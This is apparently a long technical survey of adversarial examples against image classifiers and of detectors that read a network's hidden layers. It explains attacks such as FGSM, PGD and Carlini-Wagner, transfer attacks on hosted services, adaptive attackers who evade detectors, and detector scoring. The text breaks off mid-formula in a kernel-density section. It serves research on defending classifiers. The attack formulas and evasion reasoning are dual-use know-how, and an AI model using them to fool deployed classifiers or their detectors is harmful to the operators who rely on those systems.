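# Detecting adversarial examples inside a neural network, compared with checking its inputs

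## Adversarial examples, detectors and how detectors are scored

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose, usually by very little, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The change is called a perturbation. In the usual illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats, a neural network correctly labels a photograph of a panda but mislabels an altered copy that a person cannot tell from the original. Serban, Poll and Visser recount in *Adversarial Examples* (2018) that researchers had fooled spam filters with doctored emails as early as 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), when they found that image-recognition networks fail under changes almost too small to see.

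A detector is a program that runs alongside the model and checks whether an input is adversarial, so the system can reject the input instead of acting on a wrong label. Some detectors use only the input, some only the model's final scores, and some the numbers the network computes in between. Most of the research concerns image classifiers.

### A classifier as a chain of layers

An image classifier takes a list of numbers, the pixel intensities, and returns a label. The experiments repeatedly use three collections of images: MNIST (small grey handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in total.

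The network processes these numbers in steps, or layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned vector, and applies a simple non-linear function to every entry:

$$h_i = \sigma(A_i h_{i-1} + b_i), \qquad h_0 = x.$$

A common choice for σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of $h_i$ are the activations of layer $i$, and the layers between input and output are the hidden layers. At the end of the chain the network produces one number per class, the logits $Z(x)$. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

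$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}.$$

For example, logits of 5, 3 and 0 become probabilities of roughly 88%, 12% and under 1%. The network's label is the class with the largest value. One run through the whole chain is called a forward pass. Many modern networks add branches and shortcuts between layers, but they still compute the label in stages.

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, which is a measure of how wrong the output is. The training program computes the gradient, or how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and uses it to change the weights slightly so that the loss falls. An attacker can keep the weights fixed, compute the gradient for the input's pixels instead, and change the pixels slightly so that the loss rises.

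### Measuring a perturbation

Judging whether a change is small requires a measure of distance between the clean image and its altered copy. The L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the image. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number. Suppose an attacker shifts all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full intensity. The L-infinity distance is 0.01 and the L2 distance is about 0.55. Changing only one number by 0.55 gives the same L2 distance, but an L-infinity distance 55 times larger.

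The perturbation budget (ε) is the largest distance the attacker may move an input. Papers quote it on either a 0–1 or a 0–255 pixel scale, so a budget of 8 in one paper can match a budget of 0.031 in another. Neither distance measure tracks human perception very well. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that such budgets are a poor match for real threats, but defend using them because a network that fails under such a budget will almost certainly fail in more realistic conditions too.

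Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the system handles correctly under the worst perturbation within the budget. For most networks, nobody can compute it exactly, so researchers run the best attack they have and count the inputs that the system still handles correctly. The result is only an upper bound, and it overstates robust accuracy when the attack is weak.

### Three standard attacks

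The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, keeps only the signs, and moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)).$$

Here $y$ is the correct label. They explain why such a crude step works by starting with a linear model. If the model has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, then shifting each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by $\varepsilon m n$. This movement grows with the number of inputs while the L-infinity distance stays at $\varepsilon$, so many invisible changes to the inputs add up to a large change in the output. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.007, they changed the label that GoogLeNet,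 an ImageNet classifier of the time, gave to a photograph.

FGSM is exact for a linear model such as logistic regression. In a deep network, the gradient changes along the way, so a single long step can fail to produce an adversarial example. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) measured how often FGSM could reach a randomly chosen wrong class when the step size was free to vary. It succeeded on 51% of CIFAR-10 images and 2% of ImageNet images. A version that takes many small steps succeeded on 100% and 99%, so FGSM's failures came mainly from taking a single step.

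Projected gradient descent (PGD) extends the method of taking repeated small steps. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget, takes a short step along the sign of the gradient, and projects the result back into the budget, which for L-infinity means clipping every value to within ε of the original. The attacker repeats the step and projection a set number of times, and may restart from other random points. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 starting points on individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will not do much better. They also found that PGD lowered accuracy more than FGSM did. A CIFAR-10 network that they had hardened by training it on adversarial examples labelled 87.3% of clean images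 correctly. With a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under twenty steps of PGD.

The Carlini-Wagner attack, from the same 2016 paper as the FGSM measurements, turns the problem round. Instead of doing as much damage as a fixed budget allows, it searches for the smallest perturbation δ that produces a chosen wrong class $t$. In its L2 form it minimises

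$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x+\delta)_i - Z(x+\delta)_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The left-hand term is the size of the change. The right-hand term shrinks as the target class's logit catches up with the highest logit among the other classes. With κ at zero, this term vanishes once the two logits are equal, and after that only the distance matters. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the network makes a more confident mistake. A binary search finds a constant $c$ that balances the two terms. The formula uses logits because the softmax output barely changes near a clean image and then changes sharply further away, so no single value of $c$ would suit the whole search. The attack is slow, taking thousands of gradient steps per image, though Carlini and Wagner report that it takes no more than a few minutes. It reached the target class every time, and on CIFAR-10 the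 average L2 distance was 0.33, about the same as shifting every number in the image by 0.006.

How well a detector performs depends heavily on the attack used to test it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, rebuilt a detector that reads an early hidden layer and confirmed that it flagged 99% of examples from FGSM and another simple attack. Against their own attack, the best version they could train flagged 81% of adversarial examples, along with 28% of clean images.

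All three attacks need the network's gradients, but an attacker often doesn't need access to the target, because adversarial examples built to fool one model frequently transfer to another. Szegedy and colleagues saw this between networks with different layers and between networks trained on separate data. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) trained several digit-recognition networks on separate data and found that at least 49% of the examples built for one fooled each of the others. They then attacked classification services hosted by Amazon and Google without knowing what models the services used. With 800 queries they gathered enough labels to train a substitute model, then built adversarial examples for the substitute and sent them to the services. Amazon's service misclassified 96.19% of them and Google's 88.94%. Examples don't always transfer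 between different kinds of model, though, and a neural network misclassified as few as 0.82% of those built for another kind.

### Why researchers turned to detection

The obvious remedy is a network that labels adversarial examples correctly, but attempts to build one had gone badly by 2017. In defensive distillation, a well-regarded proposal, a second network is trained on the softmax outputs of an earlier one. Early tests suggested that this would cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then found successful attacks for every image they tried. Training on adversarial examples held up better, but it left CIFAR-10 accuracy at the 45.8% already mentioned. In their 2017 paper, Carlini and Wagner say that researchers turned to detection because of this difficulty, and they examine ten detectors from seven papers, all produced within about a year.

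*Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) describes the aim of a detector as identifying and rejecting adversarial inputs. A detector therefore doesn't have to recover the right label, but its job may not be much easier than classification, as the title of *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) suggests.

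A detector can examine a classifier's input, hidden layers or output. An input-level detector reads the pixels and uses none of the classifier's computation, though it may itself be a separate neural network. *FeatureLens* (2025) is a recent example, which an operator could attach to a classifier whose internals are closed. A hidden-layer detector reads the activations $h_i$ of one or more layers. The classifier computes these anyway, so reading them requires no extra forward pass, but the operator needs access to the network's internals. An output-level detector reads only the classifier's final scores. Some output-level detectors run the classifier several times, on blurred copies of the image or with random units switched off, and compare the scores.

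### What the attacker knows

A detection rate means little unless it comes with a statement of what the attacker knew. An oblivious attacker targets the classifier without knowing that a detector exists, while an adaptive attacker knows about the detector and designs the input to pass it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that is constructed after the defence has been fully specified, uses knowledge of that defence, and is restricted only by the stated limits, such as the perturbation budget. In the strongest case, the attacker has the parameters of both the classifier and the detector and can search for a perturbation that fools both.

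Carlini and Wagner add an intermediate case, in which the attacker knows the detector's design and how the defender trained it, but not its parameters. The attacker trains a copy of the detector on similar data, finds adversarial examples that defeat the copy, and relies on those examples also defeating the original.

Security engineers normally assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, since a design is hard to keep secret for long. They call this Kerckhoffs' principle. Carlini and colleagues apply it to detectors, and describe stopping an oblivious attacker as "an absolute bare-minimum". Testing against an oblivious attacker can still rule a detector out, because an adaptive attacker can do anything an oblivious one can.

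### Scoring a detector

Most detectors give each input a suspicion score and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both. Accuracy alone doesn't show the balance between the two rates. As Carlini and Wagner point out, a detector with 60% accuracy could be very useful if it never flags a clean image, or worthless if its errors are mostly false alarms.

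Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number, the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

The AUC can mislead because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use in practice. A detector that gives 90% of adversarial inputs higher scores than any clean input, but cannot tell the other 10% from clean ones, has an AUC of 0.95. So does a detector whose true positive rate rises linearly from zero to 100% as the false positive rate goes from zero to 10%. At a false positive rate of 1%, though, the first flags about 90% of attacks and the second flags 10%. It therefore helps to have the true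 positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate, and Carlini and Wagner ask for it at 1%.

Even a 1% false positive rate can be too high when attacks are rare. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is adversarial and a detector has a 99% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate. Out of a million inputs, the detector flags 99 of the 100 adversarial ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones, or about 100 false alarms for every attack it detects. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) works through the same numbers for a medical test, then applies the reasoning to software that detects computer break-ins. If half of all inputs were adversarial, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct, so a result on a balanced test set is a poor guide to performance where attacks are rare.

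Raising the true positive rate from 99% to 100% in this example hardly helps, because it would still leave about 100 false alarms for every real one. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to roughly 1 in 10,000.

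## How a small perturbation changes a network's layers

Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a cat so that a classifier labels it a dog. The altered photograph is nearly identical to the original at the input, but its scores at the output are those of a dog. Clean photographs of cats and dogs keep the same class from input to output, so the altered photograph should follow a path through the layers that neither kind of clean photograph follows. This is the argument for looking inside the network. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) expect the altered photograph's activations to drift further from the original's with each layer. Detectors that compare early layers with late ones, such as Layer Regression, are designed to detect the resulting mismatch.

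The argument has gaps. The classification might change from cat to dog only in the final step, after the last hidden layer. Or the activations might jump from values normal for a cat to values normal for a dog, in which case a detector that examines one layer at a time would find nothing odd. A detector also can't compare the altered photograph with its original, as a researcher can. It can only compare the photograph with clean images in general.

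### Small changes add up in a weighted sum

Take a single unit in a layer, which computes a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs with weights of either 0.1 or −0.1, and an attacker who may change each input by 0.01. If the attacker aligns every change with the sign of its weight, as in FGSM, the sum moves by

$$1000 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 1.0.$$

If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the changes cancel, and the sum typically moves by only

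$$\sqrt{1000} \times 0.1 \times 0.01 \approx 0.03.$$

The two perturbations are the same size by either distance measure, but the aligned one has about 32 times the effect. With $n$ inputs the ratio is $\sqrt{n}$, or about 55 for the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. A network can therefore tolerate a lot of random noise and still fail under an aligned perturbation of the same size.

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) object to the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues. They point out that the weighted sum for the clean image also grows with the number of inputs, so the perturbation's relative effect stays the same. They enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 pixels to 200 × 200 and trained a linear classifier on each version. Both classifiers got 2.7% of clean digits wrong, and fooling either one on 99%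 of digits took a change of about 0.16 per pixel. Tanay and Griffin also constructed two classes of images, one with a black right half and one with a white right half. A linear classifier has no adversarial examples on these classes, because moving an image towards the other class just turns its right half grey.

The objection is a good argument against treating dimension as the whole explanation, because whether a shift of 1.0 matters depends on the size of the clean sum. But it doesn't change the gap between the effects of aligned and random changes. A detector depends on that gap, because the gap means that a successful perturbation has to be aligned with the network's weights.

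### From one layer to the next

Each layer applies its own weighted sums to values that the previous layer has already shifted. Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, describe the growth with Lipschitz constants. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the most by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, and for a chain of layers

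$$\mathrm{lip}(F) \le \mathrm{lip}(h_1) \cdot \mathrm{lip}(h_2) \cdots \mathrm{lip}(h_L).$$

Thirty layers that each stretch distances by a factor of up to 1.2 could together stretch them by a factor of up to about 240. Wójcik and colleagues argue that the layers' maximum factors exceed 1 in practice and that their product is usually close to the true maximum for the whole network. The product is only an upper bound, because a perturbation grows by that much only if each layer's output puts it in the direction that the next layer stretches most.

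Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, measured the growth on 30 ImageNet images. At each layer $l$ they divided the change in the activations by the size of the clean activations:

$$E_l = \frac{\|f_l(x') - f_l(x)\|}{\|f_l(x)\|}.$$

By the top layer, the adversarial perturbation was far larger than Gaussian noise on this measure. On the strongest attacks against the classifier, a network trained to remove the perturbation cut the average pixel difference from the clean image from 0.044 to 0.016, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. The remaining perturbation grew through the layers, and at the top layer it was nearly as large as it was without the cleaning.

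*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) shows the same effect visually. It compares activations for clean images and their adversarial copies halfway through a ResNet-50, a common image classifier. The adversarial copies produce strong activations in irrelevant parts of the picture.

### Off the region of natural data

A large change in the activations isn't enough to detect an attack, since two clean photographs also produce very different activations. To be detectable from its activations, the perturbed image has to produce ones that clean images don't.

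Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and natural images occupy only a thin region of the possible combinations. Researchers call this region the data manifold. In images of handwritten digits, for example, the corner pixels are always black, so an image with a faintly grey corner lies slightly outside the region of real digits. According to the off-manifold account, an adversarial perturbation pushes an image a short way out of this region, where the classifier had no training examples to learn from.

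Tanay and Griffin's boundary-tilting account explains why a small perturbation is enough to cross a classifier's boundary. Suppose that two numbers, $u$ and $v$, describe each image. One class has $u = -1$, the other has $u = 1$, and $v$ is always close to zero. The boundary $u = 0$ is a distance of about 1 from each class. The boundary $u + 10v = 0$ separates the classes equally well, because $v$ hardly varies, but it is only $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.1, from the point $(1, 0)$. The shortest path from that point to the tilted boundary runs almost entirely along $v$. Tanay and Griffin prove that, for linear classifiers, such a tilt can bring the boundary arbitrarily close to the data without reducing accuracy. They found that a stronger penalty on large weights during training reduces the tilt.

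Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, use this picture to explain why a small network attached to a classifier's hidden layers could recognise adversarial images. If the boundary lies close to the data and nearly parallel to it, attacks push images off the manifold towards that boundary. The detector then needs to learn only those directions, not every way of leaving the manifold. They add the condition that attacks must choose their perturbations in a regular way. Many perturbations of an image may fool the classifier, and an attack that picked among them irregularly would be hard to detect.

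Nobody knows the exact manifold of real photographs, so Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a dataset with a known one, using the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and a program that shifts, shears, scales and rotates them at random. For each adversarial example, they searched for the closest image that the program could have produced from the same letter and font. This was almost always the original image, so the perturbation had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. Handwritten characters gave a similar result, though they had to estimate the manifold there from each image's 50 nearest neighbours. These results directly support the off-manifold account, but the pictures were small and simple, and the attacks were allowed large perturbations, up to 0.3 on the 0–1 scale.

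*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) proposes a newer explanation, that the more dimensions there are in the region a network assigns to a class, the closer that region comes to any given point. Tests on a wide range of models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for hardened classifiers, started from images of pure noise and searched for the nearest point in the region. The squared L2 distance was about 600 for the regions with the fewest dimensions and fell towards zero for those with the most. The search gives only upper bounds on the distance, and noise stands in for natural images, though the paper presents evidence that it is a reliable substitute. If the explanation is right, an image can be inside the region that a network labels "dog" but far from any photograph of a dog. A detector that has learned the hidden-layer activations typical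 of clean dog images would then have a difference to detect.

### Where clean and adversarial activations separate

Wójcik and colleagues looked for the separation by training an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the clean activations of each of several layers. A large reconstruction error means an input's activations are unlike the clean ones, while the length of the compressed vector shows how far out the input lies among the clean ones. They tested two kinds of classifier on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). As they increased the perturbation to twice its usual size, the reconstruction error changed more than the vector's length, which fits the idea that the images leave the manifold instead of moving along it.

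The layer at which adversarial images became distinguishable from clean ones depended on the attack. FGSM images separated in the early layers. Images from PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool, which steps towards the nearest class boundary, had activations similar to those of clean images until the last layers. An early-layer detector that works well against FGSM may therefore be nearly useless against these stronger attacks.

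Researchers disagree about how sudden the separation is. In *Explainable Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks Using Activation Profiles* (2021), an image and its adversarial copy have similar activations up to a certain layer (the second convolutional layer in one example), then diverge abruptly. After that, the copy behaves more like an image of the wrong class.

In vision transformers, the effect of a perturbation grows more slowly at first. These networks cut an image into patches and pass one vector for each patch, plus one that summarises the whole image, through a series of layers. In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) made 500 pairs of clean and adversarial ImageNet images and compared each pair's vectors across the twelve layers of one such network. They used cosine similarity,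 which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. In the first three layers, the summary vectors of each pair were very similar, and 80–100% of the patch vectors had a similarity of at least 0.8. The summary vectors became less similar over the next six layers and diverged sharply in the last three, where the adversarial image's vector moved towards that of the target image.

For each image, they also listed the 2% of units that mattered most to the result, then measured what share of the adversarial image's list was missing from the clean image's. This share peaked at 60–70% in the late layers and fell sharply at the very end. Part of the late shift is guaranteed, because the attack searches for an image whose final vector matches the target's. The slow start is more informative because the attack's objective doesn't require it.

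In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tested which class a network's hidden layers indicate during an attack. They trained a linear probe on each layer of a 152-layer classifier adapted to CIFAR-10. Each probe is a single layer of weights that predicts the class from the activations. Attacks with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale fooled the classifier but only slightly lowered the probes' accuracy, except at the very last layers. The probability of the attacker's target class also rose only in those layers. So when an attack makes the classifier label a cat as a dog, the activations in most layers still indicate a cat. Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggest using this disagreement between the layers and the final output as a warning sign.

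*Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that the activations of clean and adversarial images differ substantially at every level, and traces the weakness to the early layers. Retraining only those layers on adversarial examples made a network much more robust, while retraining only the late ones did not. Despite the apparent conflict, these results are compatible with the findings above, because two vectors can have a cosine similarity above 0.8 and still differ in a consistent way. Later layers could then amplify a small but consistent difference that begins in an early layer.

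Yang and colleagues found another sign of adversarial images in the middle layers. Their method sets one pixel at a time to zero and records how much the classifier's score for its chosen class drops. On an adversarial image close to a class boundary, the drops vary much more from pixel to pixel than on a clean image. An attacker can hide this variation by altering the image further, until the network is very confident in the wrong class. They therefore recorded how units in the middle layers respond when each pixel is zeroed, and found signs of uncertainty there even when the output was confident.

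In a test on a CIFAR-10 classifier with Carlini-Wagner examples of mixed confidence, the detector had an AUC of 0.84, while three rival hidden-layer detectors scored between 0.62 and 0.65. At a false positive rate of 1%, however, it detected only 25% of the attacks. The method also needs a separate run for every pixel it removes, so the middle layers' uncertainty can't be measured in a single forward pass.

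### Noise, ordinary mistakes and strange images

A trace is of little use to a detector if harmless inputs leave it too, but random noise mostly doesn't. The comparison by Liao and colleagues supports this, as do tests by Wójcik and colleagues, who added a noisy copy of each clean image to their test sets and counted it as normal. When they trained their detector on examples of the Carlini-Wagner attack, it still separated attacked images from clean and noisy ones with an AUC of at least 0.95 for every classifier and dataset. The result covers only noisy images that the classifier labelled correctly, and the detector had seen similar noisy images in training.

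Clean images that the network misclassifies are a harder test, since they too start as one class and end as another. Carrara, Falchi and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting adversarial example attacks to deep neural networks*, ran this test on an ImageNet classifier. For each image, they found the 1,000 training images with the most similar activations in a late hidden layer. They then scored the image by how many of these belonged to the class the classifier chose, giving closer ones more weight. A low score suggests that the label doesn't fit the activations. With the threshold set so that both kinds of error were equally common, the score distinguished adversarial images from correctly classified ones with 85.0% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 63.6% when distinguishing 999 misclassified clean images from correctly classified ones, where guessing would give 50%. With a much lower threshold, the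 detector kept over 98% of the correctly classified images and rejected more than 40% of adversarial images from FGSM, more than 50% of those from an older optimisation attack, and about 10% of the misclassified clean images.

Ordinary mistakes leave a trace similar to an attack's, but weaker. Some of the difference probably arises because Carrara and colleagues picked each attack's target class at random. An attack might therefore make the classifier label a dog as a parrot, whereas a classifier's own mistakes tend to be between things that look alike. The adversarial images they found hardest to detect often shared visual features with the target class. An attacker who is content with a similar-looking wrong class could expect to leave a weaker trace.

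Very strange inputs are easy to spot in a network's activations. In *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks*, Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš (2022) generated noise patterns that a network assigned to some class with at least 95% confidence. In two-dimensional maps of the activations, these patterns were well separated from clean test images at every layer. Adversarial examples were mixed in with the clean images at most layers and began to separate only towards the final ones. A detector that looks for unusual activations will therefore tend to flag odd but harmless images more readily than a careful attack.

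### A trace of the attack, or of adversarial examples?

Pócoš and colleagues also tested the forward-pass argument on two MNIST classifiers and one CIFAR-10 classifier. For each adversarial example, they found its nearest neighbours in a hidden layer among training images of the correct class and of the wrong class that the network had chosen. If the argument holds, the neighbours should switch from mostly the correct class to mostly the wrong class as the image passes through the layers. They did for PGD, and in two of the three networks almost all the neighbours belonged to the wrong class after several layers. For the Carlini-Wagner attack and a variant that minimises the sum of the absolute changes, the neighbours often still came mostly from the correct class near the last hidden layer, even though the network misclassified the images.

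The size of the perturbation may explain much of the contrast between the two attacks. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance was 1.46 for the PGD examples and 0.21 for the Carlini-Wagner ones. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the change, so its images end up just inside the region of another class, and their detour is correspondingly short.

Detection also depends on the confidence an attacker chooses. When Yang and colleagues trained and tested their detector on a single version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, its AUC was 0.995. After they trained it on examples of mixed confidence, its AUC was 0.988 on high-confidence examples but 0.711 on low-confidence ones. They suspect that the traces described in earlier work exist only near the decision boundary. Their results show at least that images just across the boundary differ, in the features a detector uses, from images far beyond it, and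 that training a detector to recognise one kind can make it worse at recognising the other.

The clearest sign that detectors learn particular attacks comes from Wójcik and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 with one of their classifiers, a detector trained on examples of the Carlini-Wagner attack had an AUC of 0.98 against it, while a version trained only on clean images scored 0.68. The two versions also use different features, but Wójcik and colleagues found that the choice of features hardly affected the results of the detector trained on attacks. A model of the clean activations should have been enough if adversarial examples lay far outside them, so most of the detector's success seems to depend on learning the direction in which the attack pushes the activations.

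That direction depends on what the attack targets. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also attacked the probes on individual hidden layers instead of the classifier's output. The attacked probe's accuracy fell to zero, but the damage was mostly confined to nearby layers, and attacks on early layers left middle and late ones largely intact. Ordinary attacks do little damage to the middle layers because they target only the output. An attacker can target an internal representation instead. *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025) shows this on medical images, where changes too small to notice made one image's internal representation match that of a very different image. A detector that reads only that representation has little information with which to detect the attack. A later section covers attacks that evade detectors by imitating normal activations.

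Adversarial examples don't have to leave the manifold either. Stutz and colleagues searched for them among the images that their letter program could produce, and did the same with learned image generators for real datasets. They found many, though with more difficulty than usual. Typical changes removed the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. They regard such images as ordinary generalisation errors, which more training data reduces. A detector that looks for departures from natural data can't catch these images because, by definition, they don't depart from it.

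The trace a perturbation leaves may also depend on how the classifier was trained. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that training on adversarial examples removes the decision boundary's tilt. An attack would then have to move an image towards real examples of the other class, so the result would lie closer to natural data. If this is correct, adversarial training makes adversarial examples harder to produce, but leaves fewer signs for a detector to find in those that remain.

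## Detectors that examine one layer at a time

The simplest hidden-layer detectors search one layer at a time for the traces that an attack leaves. Some are classifiers trained to distinguish the activations of clean images from those of attacked ones. Others describe only the clean activations and measure how badly a new input fits that description. Many combine scores from several layers but compute each layer's score independently. Most of these detectors date from 2016 to 2021. The results below are for oblivious attackers.

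### A small network trained on activations

Metzen and colleagues built a detector that is a small neural network branching off the classifier at one layer. It uses that layer's activations to estimate the probability $p$ that the input is adversarial.

They first train the classifier on clean images as usual. They then run one attack against it to make an adversarial copy of every training image, which gives a dataset of twice the original size, half clean and half adversarial. Next they freeze the classifier's weights, so that its labels stay exactly as they were, and train only the detector. The training minimises the cross-entropy

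$$-\big[a \log p + (1-a)\log(1-p)\big],$$

where $a$ is 1 for an adversarial image and 0 for a clean one. If the detector gives an adversarial image a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. If it gives the same image a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30.

The CIFAR-10 classifier was a 32-layer residual network, which has shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it. It labelled 91.3% of clean test images correctly. Metzen and colleagues compared several depths, then attached the detector to a middle layer for most attacks and to a later one for DeepFool. They tested FGSM and both L2 and L-infinity versions of DeepFool and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random starting point. The L-infinity limits for FGSM and BIM ranged from 1 to 4 on the 0–255 pixel scale, changes too small for a person to see.

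The test set was also half adversarial, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The detector scored above 80% on every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% on every attack that cut it below 10%. Larger perturbations fooled the classifier more often but were easier to detect. At 90% accuracy, the detector would wrongly flag one clean image in ten if its errors fell equally on both halves of the test set.

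For larger photographs, they picked ten ImageNet classes at random and attached the detector to VGG-16, a standard ImageNet classifier, about four-fifths of the way through its image-processing layers. The detector was at least 85% accurate on every attack except the L2 version of BIM with the smallest perturbation budget, where it did no better than guessing. A detector trained on the same attack with three times the budget classified 78% of that same test set correctly, so the smallest perturbations were detectable even though training on them had failed to produce a working detector.

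Detectors trained on one attack often worked on others, but not always. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained on small perturbations also recognised larger ones from the same attack, but one trained on larger perturbations was bad at recognising small ones. Detectors trained on BIM did well on FGSM and fairly well on DeepFool. Those trained on FGSM did not do well on BIM, and those trained on DeepFool did poorly on the other attacks.

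On the ImageNet classes, DeepFool was instead the best attack to train on, and detectors trained on it were 81–91% accurate on all the attacks. A detector trained on the L2 version of BIM scored 90% on that attack but only 61% on the L-infinity version. Metzen and colleagues conclude that detectors transfer best between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones. DeepFool's ranking differed between the two datasets, which suggests that a defender can't easily tell in advance which attack to train on.

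### Statistics from convolutional layers

Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, began with principal component analysis (PCA), which ranks directions by how much a set of points varies along them. They applied it to the activations of one late layer of a VGG network for 50,000 clean ImageNet images and 4,000 adversarial ones. The adversarial images were mixed in with the clean ones along the directions where the images varied most, but some lay five or ten standard deviations from the centre along directions where clean images hardly varied.

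A classifier that used only these low-variance directions separated the two groups with more than 99% accuracy. Li and Li abandoned it because these directions contribute almost nothing to the network's output, so an attacker who knew of the detector could remove the deviation and still fool the network.

Li and Li turned to the convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, one for each position, called a feature map. One image therefore gives a distribution of values for each filter, which they summarised by its minimum, maximum and 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They also applied PCA to the filters' values at each position, divided each component by its spread among clean images, and averaged the absolute results over the positions.

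These statistics go into a cascade of support vector machines, simple classifiers that separate two groups with as wide a margin as possible. The first machine uses the statistics of the first convolutional layer. Images it confidently classifies as clean leave the cascade, and the rest go on to a second machine that also uses the statistics of the second layer, and so on. In early experiments on VGG, the first machine cleared more than 80% of clean images and no adversarial ones.

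The cascade flags an image only if every stage does, so the rates multiply:

$$T = \prod_i t_i, \qquad F = \prod_i f_i,$$

where $t_i$ and $f_i$ are the true and false positive rates at stage $i$, among the images that reach it. For AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers, Li and Li set each stage to keep 97% of adversarial images. Five such stages keep about 86%. If each stage also kept half of the clean images that reached it, the whole cascade would flag only 3% of clean images.

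They trained the cascade on 2,000 adversarial images from the optimisation attack of Szegedy and colleagues. Statistics from a single layer gave an accuracy of 58–79% on AlexNet and 71–84% on VGG-16. The cascade raised this to 83.4% on AlexNet, with an AUC of 0.907, and to 90.7% on VGG-16. On a 50-layer residual network, a cascade trained on DeepFool images had an AUC above 0.9 against the same attack.

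Without further training, the AlexNet cascade also detected images from an evolutionary algorithm, with an AUC of 0.982. This is little evidence of how well it would detect unseen attacks that alter a photograph slightly, although Li and Li present it as evidence that the method generalises. The evolved images are patterns in which no person would recognise the object the network identifies, and Pócoš and colleagues found that strange images are easy to detect from a network's activations.

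### Kernel density

The alternative to learning from attacks is to model the clean activations and flag whatever doesn't fit. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, measure how densely clean images surround an input in the last hidden layer. They store that layer's activations for every training image. When the classifier gives a new input $x$ the label $t$, they compute

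$$K(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

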